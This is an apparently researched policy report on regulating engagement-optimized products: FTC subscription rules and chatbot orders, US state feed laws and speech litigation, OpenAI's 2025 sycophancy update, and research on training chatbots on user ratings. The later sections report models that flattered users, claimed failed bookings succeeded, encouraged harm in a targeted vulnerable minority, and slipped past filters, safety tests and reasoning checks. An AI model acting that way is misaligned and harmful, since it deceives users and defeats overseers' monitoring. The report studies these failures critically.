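ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel but does not define "simple", so the FTC has to argue in each case that a company's process is not simple. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general rule that cancelling must be at least as easy as signing up. Under that rule, it could have proved a breach without internal documents by comparing the six clicks needed to leave Amazon's service with the one or two needed to join.

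The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of a proposed rule if it expects the annual economic effect to exceed $100 million. Congress introduced this requirement in 1980, during the reaction to the FTC's plan for children's advertising. The FTC had not published the analysis, and argued that the effect would be smaller and that the omission was harmless in any case. The court called the procedural deficiencies "fatal", according to the law firm Keller and Heckman, but did not reject the idea of the rule.

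The Eighth Circuit's ruling undid almost six years of work, which the FTC had begun by asking for comments in October 2019. It also restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only arrangements, such as book clubs, in which the seller sends goods unless the customer refuses them (Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*). ROSCA and state subscription laws still apply (Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule*, 2025).

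Two advocacy groups petitioned the FTC in November 2025 to restart its click-to-cancel rulemaking (Kelley Drye's *FTC Quietly Reopens Click to Cancel Rulemaking in Response to Petition*), and it did so on 11 March 2026. In its notice, the FTC included no draft text and asked whether a new rule is necessary (Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). But it also wrote that complaints and recent cases "show continued unlawful negative option marketing practices" (quoted in Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices*). The comment period ended on 13 April (Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking*), and the FTC appears not to have proposed a rule by early December.

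The FTC continues to sue under ROSCA. In January 2026 it accused JustAnswer, which sells access to experts, of advertising a price of $1 to $5 while charging monthly fees of up to $125, Rijo reports. In October it and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly for allegedly failing to explain adequately how to cancel a subscription, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026).

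### The orders to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots, conversational AIs designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. It used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for a study of how such chatbots affect young people's relationships and mental health. She cited reports that employees might have warned their companies that the companies were doing too little to protect young users.

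In its orders, the FTC asks how the companies "monetize user engagement", generate answers, develop and approve characters, and measure, test and monitor negative effects (Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*, the FTC also wants data on the time people spend with companion chatbots and on the most popular characters.

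The answers could show that a company earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer, but they might not show whether the company trained the chatbot for long conversations. The agency's public summary of its questions does not mention reward signals or launch metrics, so a company could leave them out and answer the question about money with its subscription and advertising figures.

By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have published a report from the study or brought a case based on it. On 30 September 2026 news outlets reported that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency opened the investigation in the summer, but the reports did not describe the conduct it was examining. A spokesperson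 declined to say more (Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*), so it is unclear whether the investigation resulted from the study or concerns engagement.

In July the FTC had also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, but it concerned alleged political bias (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). State legislators have been more active on chatbot safety, with nearly 100 bills by August (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026).

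### An honest assistant trained for retention

Suppose a company sells an assistant for $20 a month, states the price clearly, and lets people cancel with one click. The assistant never claims to be human or conscious. In training, the company rewards the assistant partly based on whether users return within seven days. The assistant learns to praise users' plans and to leave conversations slightly unfinished.

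The FTC could not use ROSCA here, because the company meets all three of its requirements. A deception claim would also fail unless the company or the assistant misled people. The FTC's easiest case would probably be one where the company advertised that it did not optimize for return visits, since the company's own training records could prove that false. Without deception, the FTC would have to rely on an unfairness claim.

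The fee is a weak basis for claiming substantial injury, since users agreed to it and received the service. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, health risks and small harms to many people can count as substantial injury, but emotional harm alone ordinarily cannot. The FTC would therefore want evidence of harm such as lost sleep or delayed medical care. Delayed care is a realistic concern because nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit office.

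The FTC would also have to connect the injury to the training. Suppose that in an A/B test, 4,000 of 10,000 users return to the old version within a week, and 4,300 of another 10,000 return to the new one. The new version brought back about 300 more people, but the FTC could not tell from the count whether it helped them or made it harder for them to stay away. To find out, the FTC would need a second measure from the same test, such as night-time use or whether people stayed longer than they intended.

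Fortnite players could not reasonably avoid purchases they did not know they were making. A user of this assistant knows a conversation is going on and can close the app or cancel, so the honest interface is the company's best defense, at least for adult users.

The FTC could reply that users cannot know why the assistant praises their plans. Someone who takes the praise as an honest opinion has no reason to discount it, or to suspect that the company selected this behavior because it brings people back. The 1980 statement also treats undue influence over highly susceptible people as a possible obstacle to free choice. The undue influence argument is much more promising for children or people in a mental health crisis than for adults in general.

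People also return to an assistant because it explains things well or remembers what they are working on, and training for retention may improve those qualities too. The company would count all of this as a benefit. The FTC would have to separate the training's useful effects from its harmful ones, ideally by comparing the assistant with a version trained without the retention reward. If that version answered equally well and caused less harm, the reward would have little benefit to weigh against the injury. But the company might never have built that version, and building it would be expensive for the FTC.

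For most adults, the claim would probably fail because they could reasonably have avoided the injury, even if the FTC could prove there was one. The claim would have a better chance if a company had tested the assistant on teenagers, seen that the version trained for retention kept them up at night, and launched it anyway. A company that never measured night-time use would have no such result to hand over, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against measuring it.

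## US state limits on personalized feeds for minors

The FTC would struggle to challenge a product that doesn't deceive users and that adults can leave whenever they like. New York and California have focused on children instead, passing laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors a personalized feed unless a parent agrees. Technology companies are challenging both laws in court, arguing that choosing what to show people is a form of speech. If they win, it will be harder for any American legislature to regulate what a feed is optimized for.

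### How the laws define an addictive feed

California's SB 976 defines a feed of user-generated media as "addictive" if the platform selects or orders the items using, even in part, information that the user provided or that is "otherwise associated with the user or the user's device." Davila (2026), the federal trial judge in the California cases, lists the exceptions in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. A platform may still show minors search results, private messages and media from creators they have expressly asked for. It may also offer the next item in a creator's existing series if it does not play automatically.

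New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar definition. It covers feeds that select content based on information persistently associated with a user or device, or on the user's earlier interactions with user-generated content, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Without parental consent, minors get a feed of posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first, according to the trade publication Net Influencer.

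Despite the word "addictive", neither definition mentions time spent, return visits or any other optimization objective. The table applies them to four simplified feeds.

| Feed offered to a minor | Uses the minor's data | Ranks for time spent | "Addictive feed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Only the list of accounts | No | No |
| Videos that hold all viewers longest | No | Yes | No |
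| Videos predicted to hold this viewer longest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Videos this viewer is predicted to call worthwhile | Yes | No | Yes |

The second feed falls outside the definition even though it ranks for time spent. The EU's rule on feeds without profiling also allows this. The fourth needs a parent's permission even though it aims at something most parents would want. The definition is a reasonable shortcut if personalization causes most of the harm, and personalization is much easier to check than what a feed is optimized for. An inspector could open two accounts, give them different viewing histories and see whether their feeds differ.

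New York's law covers a platform if its monthly users spend at least 20 percent of their time there on addictive feeds, measured over any six-month period. If users average 50 minutes a day on a platform, the law applies when 12 of those minutes go to such feeds (24 percent) but not when 8 do (16 percent). Platforms near the threshold will have to measure time on their feeds carefully, which would give the state a useful record.

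California comes closer to regulating engagement itself. Platforms must let parents limit a child's time on an addictive feed, and the default limit is one hour a day unless a verified parent changes it. This caps the time that the feed is optimized to increase, but a platform may still rank content for attention within the hour.

### Age checks and the position in December 2026

New York will require platforms to confirm that a user is at least 18, or obtain verifiable parental consent, before showing a personalized feed. At least one way of proving age must work without government identification, and each method must pass an accuracy test every year. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) quotes an executive at Verifymy, which sells age checks. The company can scan a user's face or look up where an email address has been used before.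 An address used with a mortgage provider, for example, probably belongs to an adult.

California at first restricted only platforms that actually knew a user was a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also assess users' ages under regulations from the state's attorney general. The California Department of Justice published its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) in May but does not seem to have issued final regulations by early December.

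California has passed a stricter law for under-16s, AB 1709. An earlier version, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), would have barred them from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. The legislature replaced the account ban with a ban on features.

| Law | Minors covered | Main limits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
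| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | No personalized feed, and no notifications about it from midnight to 6 a.m., without parental consent | Starts 25 January 2027; lawsuit pending |
| California, SB 976 | Under 18 | No personalized feed without parental consent; one-hour default limit | Court refused to block the feed rules in August; appeal pending |
| California, AB 1709 | Under 16 | No personalized feeds, infinite scroll or autoplay | Starts 1 January 2027; three lawsuits pending |

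NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the New York law on 23 November. The group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that age checks burden adults who want to keep their personalized feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). Each breach of the law could cost a platform up to $5,000.

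Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits against AB 1709 on 4 November. They rely on free speech and on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and they argue that the state is making decisions that belong to parents (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*).

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from abridging freedom of speech. The companies' case against the feed laws has three premises:

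1. Ranking posts is editorial expression, like an editor's choice of articles.
2. A limit on ranking therefore limits the platform's speech.
3. Such a limit must pass heightened scrutiny, meaning that the state must show an important interest and a law closely fitted to it.

The companies lose if any of these fails. So far the courts have concentrated on whether ranking is expression at all.

### Ranking as editorial expression

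The companies' best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts but said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own content standards. It relied partly on a 1974 ruling that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from politicians it had criticized.

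In a footnote, the *Moody* majority said it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. That left open whether the First Amendment protects such feeds, the question that matters most for SB 976. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform expresses anything when its algorithm automatically gives each person whatever it predicts they will like.

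NetChoice had challenged SB 976 both as a whole and as it applied to five of its members. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both challenges to the feed rule in September 2025. The court's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) placed feeds on a spectrum, from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' "revealed preferences" back to them. A judge has to examine each platform's algorithm to know where its feed belongs, so NetChoice could not argue the point on its members' behalf. The challenge to the rule as a whole failed because NetChoice had not shown that its unconstitutional applications would substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The court did not decide whether any particular feed was speech.

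In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit again criticized NetChoice for bringing a broad challenge without enough analysis or evidence, this time over California's design code for children, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). EPIC is a privacy group that filed briefs supporting SB 976.

By then Meta, TikTok and Google had brought their own cases, with evidence about their systems. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" affect every feed it offers. TikTok told the court that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the videos fit TikTok's values and that the viewer will find them informative or entertaining.

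Davila rejected these arguments on 5 August 2026. He accepted that a company expresses a view when it bans hate speech, because people at the company wrote a rule about what is unacceptable. But when a platform's algorithm shows someone cat videos, nobody at the platform has decided that cats are good. The software predicts from past behavior that this person will watch them. Davila called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

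The companies replied that people design these systems, and that one of their choices was to make engagement the objective. Davila answered that the companies had not shown this choice to be expressive on its own. If higher courts agree, a state could restrict an engagement objective without having to justify the restriction as a limit on speech.

He also held that moderation and personalization can be separated, which the companies denied. They have a point, since Facebook has combined quality terms, such as one demoting clickbait, with predictions of what each person will do in the same ranking. But a platform could remove only the personal predictions and keep the clickbait term.

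The weaker part of the ruling is its emphasis on moral judgement. A bookseller who recommends a thriller to a regular customer makes no moral judgement about thrillers, but most people would call the recommendation speech. Davila could answer that the bookseller picked the book, while no one at TikTok picked the video. That answer depends on how far choosing a formula counts as choosing what it selects, a question *Moody* did not settle. *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) calls the decision a blow to platforms' speech rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

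The decision is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he also refused to block the feed rules during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. California filed its brief in the Ninth Circuit in October.

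### Limits on data as limits on speech

Even if some ranking is expression, a law limiting the data used for ranking might not restrict that expression. SB 976 restricts one input to the ranking. It does not make a platform carry any message or stop it from removing posts it dislikes.

The companies cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to market medicines to them. Like the feed laws, Vermont's law restricted the use of data. Davila distinguished the case by arguing that a sales pitch is already speech, and the data only made it more persuasive, whereas a personalized feed has no message apart from the data. This distinction works only if he is right that the feed is not expression.

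Users also have rights, including a right to receive information. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) makes this argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often criticizes the same companies. Davila replied that SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search. Teenagers can't search for a subject they have never heard of, but they can follow accounts, and a platform can still recommend the same popular videos to everyone. The law therefore makes discovery harder without preventing it.

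### Heightened scrutiny

Davila found no speech to protect, so he did not test the law against heightened scrutiny. A higher court that disagreed would have to decide which level of scrutiny to apply. US courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech regardless of its content, and strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to laws that single out particular content.

Under either test, California would need evidence of harm. Its legislature cited findings that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and that more than a third report using it "constantly". It also cited a US Surgeon General's report that associated social media use with worse sleep, depression and self-harm. This evidence supports the state's interest in protecting children but does not show that personalization causes the harm. The experiment Meta ran with academics in 2020 suggests that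 chronological feeds reduce time spent, while the 2023 experiment on X found no effect on well-being. The state therefore has better evidence that its rule would reduce use than that it would improve mental health, though neither experiment tested the laws' effect on children.

The Ninth Circuit has not accepted every rule aimed at compulsive use. In the 2025 case, it found that California probably could not require platforms to hide "like" counts from minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. Yet at the hearing, Judge Ryan Nelson had said that addictive algorithms "might be actually worse than a carcinogen".

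Age checks raise a further problem because adults must go through them too. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. States may keep pornography from minors, but most of a social media feed is lawful for a 15-year-old to see, so New York can't simply rely on that precedent.

### Banning the data or banning the objective

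Under Davila's reasoning, a state could let platforms personalize minors' feeds but forbid them to rank for time spent or return visits. Such a law would survive for the same reason as SB 976, since he did not consider the choice of an engagement objective expressive.

If the Ninth Circuit decides that personalized feeds are partly speech, it becomes harder to compare a privacy rule with a ban on optimizing for engagement. The ban would fit the alleged harm better. A teenager could still get recommendations based on an interest in astronomy, and adults might not need age checks if the ban applied to everyone. But it would regulate a platform's reasons for selecting posts. That looks more like interference with an editor's judgement than a privacy rule does, and a newspaper could fairly object to a similar law against choosing front-page stories because they sell copies.

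The objective would also be harder to define and prove. YouTube told Davila's court that its recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction", and a judge would need its launch records to find out whether return visits count towards that. For now the data rule is probably safer to defend, because the companies have been losing the argument that feeds are speech. The objective rule becomes more attractive if courts start asking how closely a law fits the harm.

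### The 2026 trials

Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general have also sued over the same designs under older laws on negligence and consumer protection. In the first such case to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent.

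Her lawyers used internal documents to show that Meta had been trying to increase usage. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12 percent. A later document gave milestones for average daily Instagram use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Targets like these are more direct evidence of an engagement objective than anything the EU's Digital Services Act requires the companies to publish.

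A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about child sexual exploitation and misleading claims about safety, so the verdict is less relevant to addictive design. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

Section 230 has not kept such cases from juries. The Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal by Meta days before another trial in August, holding that the statute can be a defense against liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

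Later that month, Net Influencer reports, Meta agreed to pay dozens of states up to $18 billion to settle claims that its products harm children. It also agreed to feature changes similar to those in AB 1709, whose limits cover endless scrolling and autoplay, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so the settlement equals about a month of revenue, compared with about eleven minutes for its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award. The settlement is large enough to affect how Meta designs its products, especially if more states and families sue, though its teams may keep their targets for how many minutes people spend on them each day.

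## OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy update and the use of user feedback in training

Meta's targets for minutes of use became public through a lawsuit, whereas OpenAI voluntarily disclosed comparable evidence about ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 had made the assistant sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users even when that was inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI had added users' ratings to its training rewards, then released the update because it did well in user tests, despite its own testers' doubts.

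### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

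OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a more technical account. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

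Suppose someone shows the assistant a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If thumbs count for a fifth of the reward, the frank answer has the higher expected reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two fifths, the flattering answer has the higher expected reward, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published how it weighted the reward signals. Neither of its accounts reports a trial that removed only the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that change.

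OpenAI usually tests such adjustments separately, merges them into one model and evaluates the result. The merged model did well on most of the prepared tests, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they mostly worried about tone and style and did not flag sycophancy by name. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

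The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an article about this period. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes the article, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about a model the newspaper calls "too eager to keep the conversation going", but was overruled when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI says only that users liked the model, but the company also looks at usage patterns in these tests, so the two accounts are compatible. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI released the model partly because it kept users coming back.

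The rollback did not solve the whole problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first warning signs to March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. That was a month before the update, so the version OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

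OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early and said it would explain each update's known limitations. The launch-blocking policy would probably have changed the April decision if managers had trusted the testers' impressions. OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", but this is harder to assess because it did not explain how it would measure satisfaction.

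### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reported what happens when users' ratings are the main reward in training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model answered users simulated by other language models and received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on these ratings before the next round.

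The researchers wrote about 128,000 opening situations with the help of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and grouped them into four settings.

| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
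| Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after the act | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations. Similar changes occurred in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

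Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users open to manipulation. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable 2 percent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when other details distinguished the two groups, so the model did not need explicit information about who was gullible.

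Targeting emerged because it earned the highest total reward. A model that treated all users alike would lose approval either from the 2 percent who were vulnerable, if it encouraged nobody, or from the other 98 percent, if it encouraged everyone. Targeting could also look like progress in a launch test. If the approval rate rose from 50 to 90 percent among vulnerable users and stayed the same among the rest, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points. An inspector who tried the model with 50 randomly chosen user profiles would have a 36 percent chance of including no vulnerable users.

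Training on ratings from ordinary users can teach a model to please each user individually. This risk is mostly absent with paid reviewers, because the model usually knows nothing about the person judging its answer and can only learn what pleases reviewers in general. Users reveal their worries and habits as they talk, and a memory feature can carry that information into later conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

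### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests could have believed the remedy had worked.

The tests were poor at detecting harmful behavior in any case. Training on user feedback often did not change scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. General test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger targeted behavior.

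The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. It often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead discourage people from traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter could detect a false confirmation much more easily than a remark about the weather timed to discourage a trip. A rule that banned false statements by assistants would also miss such remarks.

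Reading the model's reasoning did not solve the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who looked only for openly malicious plans would seldom have found one. The written thoughts may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

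All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They also let user ratings dominate the training, whereas OpenAI's update included other rewards that discouraged flattery. The experiments therefore don't show how many ChatGPT users encountered manipulation, but they do show that it can develop when only a small group of users is vulnerable to it.

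### Training for sales, votes and longer conversations

Besides their experiments with social media posts, El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred and campaign speeches that simulated voters preferred. They did not ask the models for misleading claims in either setting, but in their headline results, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation.

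Chai, which runs a companion chatbot app, had already tried optimizing conversations with real people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a reward model trained to predict which replies would keep a user talking. The chatbot wrote several replies, and the software rejected those the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer. Retention rose by more than 30 percent for one model, but neither figure measures whether users were better off.

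Chai's method also matters for how a legislator defines training. The company selected replies while people were using the app and did not need to retrain the chatbot that wrote them. A rule against rewarding the chatbot for engagement during its own training would not have covered the system.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. On the same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

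OpenAI also says in the statement that it pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. So the company plays down engagement as a goal but still measures retention. It argues that people who get real help will come back and keep subscribing, so its interests match theirs. That is quite plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT to understand a lab result, but an emotionally dependent user will also return every day. OpenAI acknowledges in the same statement that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of dependency.

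According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the Model Spec's "No other objectives" section commits the company to optimizing responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is close to a rule about objectives that a legislator might write. But it is open to interpretation, because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and a commitment about responses does not necessarily cover the choice between two finished models.

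OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of what its models can do. The Spec explicitly leaves out many details of training and of the product around the model. OpenAI has published a set of tests that compare its models' behavior with the Spec, which gives outsiders something concrete to check. But the tests cover only a model's answers, and a model chosen because it kept more users could still answer every question well.

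On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which are meant to guide the model in situations that instructions do not cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new text also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Under the updated Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond after learning about overlooked consequences, but leave the decision to the user.

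This guidance fits the April 2025 failure well, since a person praised for a bad business plan might, on reflection, have wanted criticism. Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Sycophancy is often a difficult case, because encouragement that may be kind and useful to a nervous beginner could harm someone about to spend their savings.

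Anthropic made a similar commitment in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, its competing assistant. The constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, criticizes technology optimized for attention. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would return to a trusted person who cares about them. Like OpenAI's Spec, the document mostly concerns the model's conduct and does not specify which usage figures may decide a release.

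### Growth targets and advertising

OpenAI's business goals put pressure on these commitments. In October 2025, product head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange", citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. The newer GPT-5 was not connecting with users well enough, and OpenAI aimed to increase daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

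This target is consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI said it watched daily returns. The company could also meet it by attracting new users or adding useful features. But a team judged by daily users has a reason to prefer the version that brings people back most often, whatever their reason for returning. The target came only six months after a release in which, by the newspaper's account, OpenAI overrode its testers partly because of return visits.

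Some users want the warmth that OpenAI has tried to restrain. When the company moved to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group begged Altman to keep it, and one user wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had taken users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of those models can choose a "friendly" style and adjust the warmth. A setting that people choose openly is easier to defend than warmth selected because it raises retention, although a dependent user may well choose the warmest setting.

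Advertising gives AI companies a stronger commercial reason to encourage frequent use. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence answers and that it did not optimize for time spent. That month, Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether they open ChatGPT five times or fifty, and the extra conversations add to OpenAI's computing costs. An advertisement earns money only when someone sees it. OpenAI's claim that its goals match its users' goals is therefore more convincing for subscribers than for people on the free plan. Subscriptions do not fully align those goals, because OpenAI still needs people to renew.

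### Choosing the best of ten models

A developer can increase retention without putting it into any training reward. Suppose engineers build ten candidate models that differ in their data and training settings. The candidates' seven-day retention follows a normal distribution, with an average of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the company picks one at random, expected retention is 40 percent. If it measures retention without error and releases the best candidate, the expected result is

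$$40 + 1.54 \times 0.5 = 40.77 \text{ percent}$$

The highest of ten normally distributed values is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is about 0.77 percentage points, even though training includes no engagement term. For a service with 500 million weekly users, that could mean nearly four million more people returning in a given week. The gain grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly.

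| Candidates tested | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain in retention, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Real tests contain error, so the company will sometimes choose a candidate that scored higher by chance over a better one. With 20,000 users per candidate, the standard error of each retention figure would be about 0.35 points, which reduces the average gain to 0.63. The test would need 200,000 people, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

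OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If a company chose the best of ten candidates each time, and each new set varied around the previous winner as before, five rounds of error-free selection would raise retention by almost 4 points in total. This estimate is generous because engineers may run out of easy improvements.

Selecting for retention also increases any trait that correlates with it. If sycophancy had a correlation of 0.4 with retention across the candidates, choosing the one with the highest retention would raise sycophancy by 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.6 standard deviations, on average. Usefulness would rise by the same amount if it had the same correlation.

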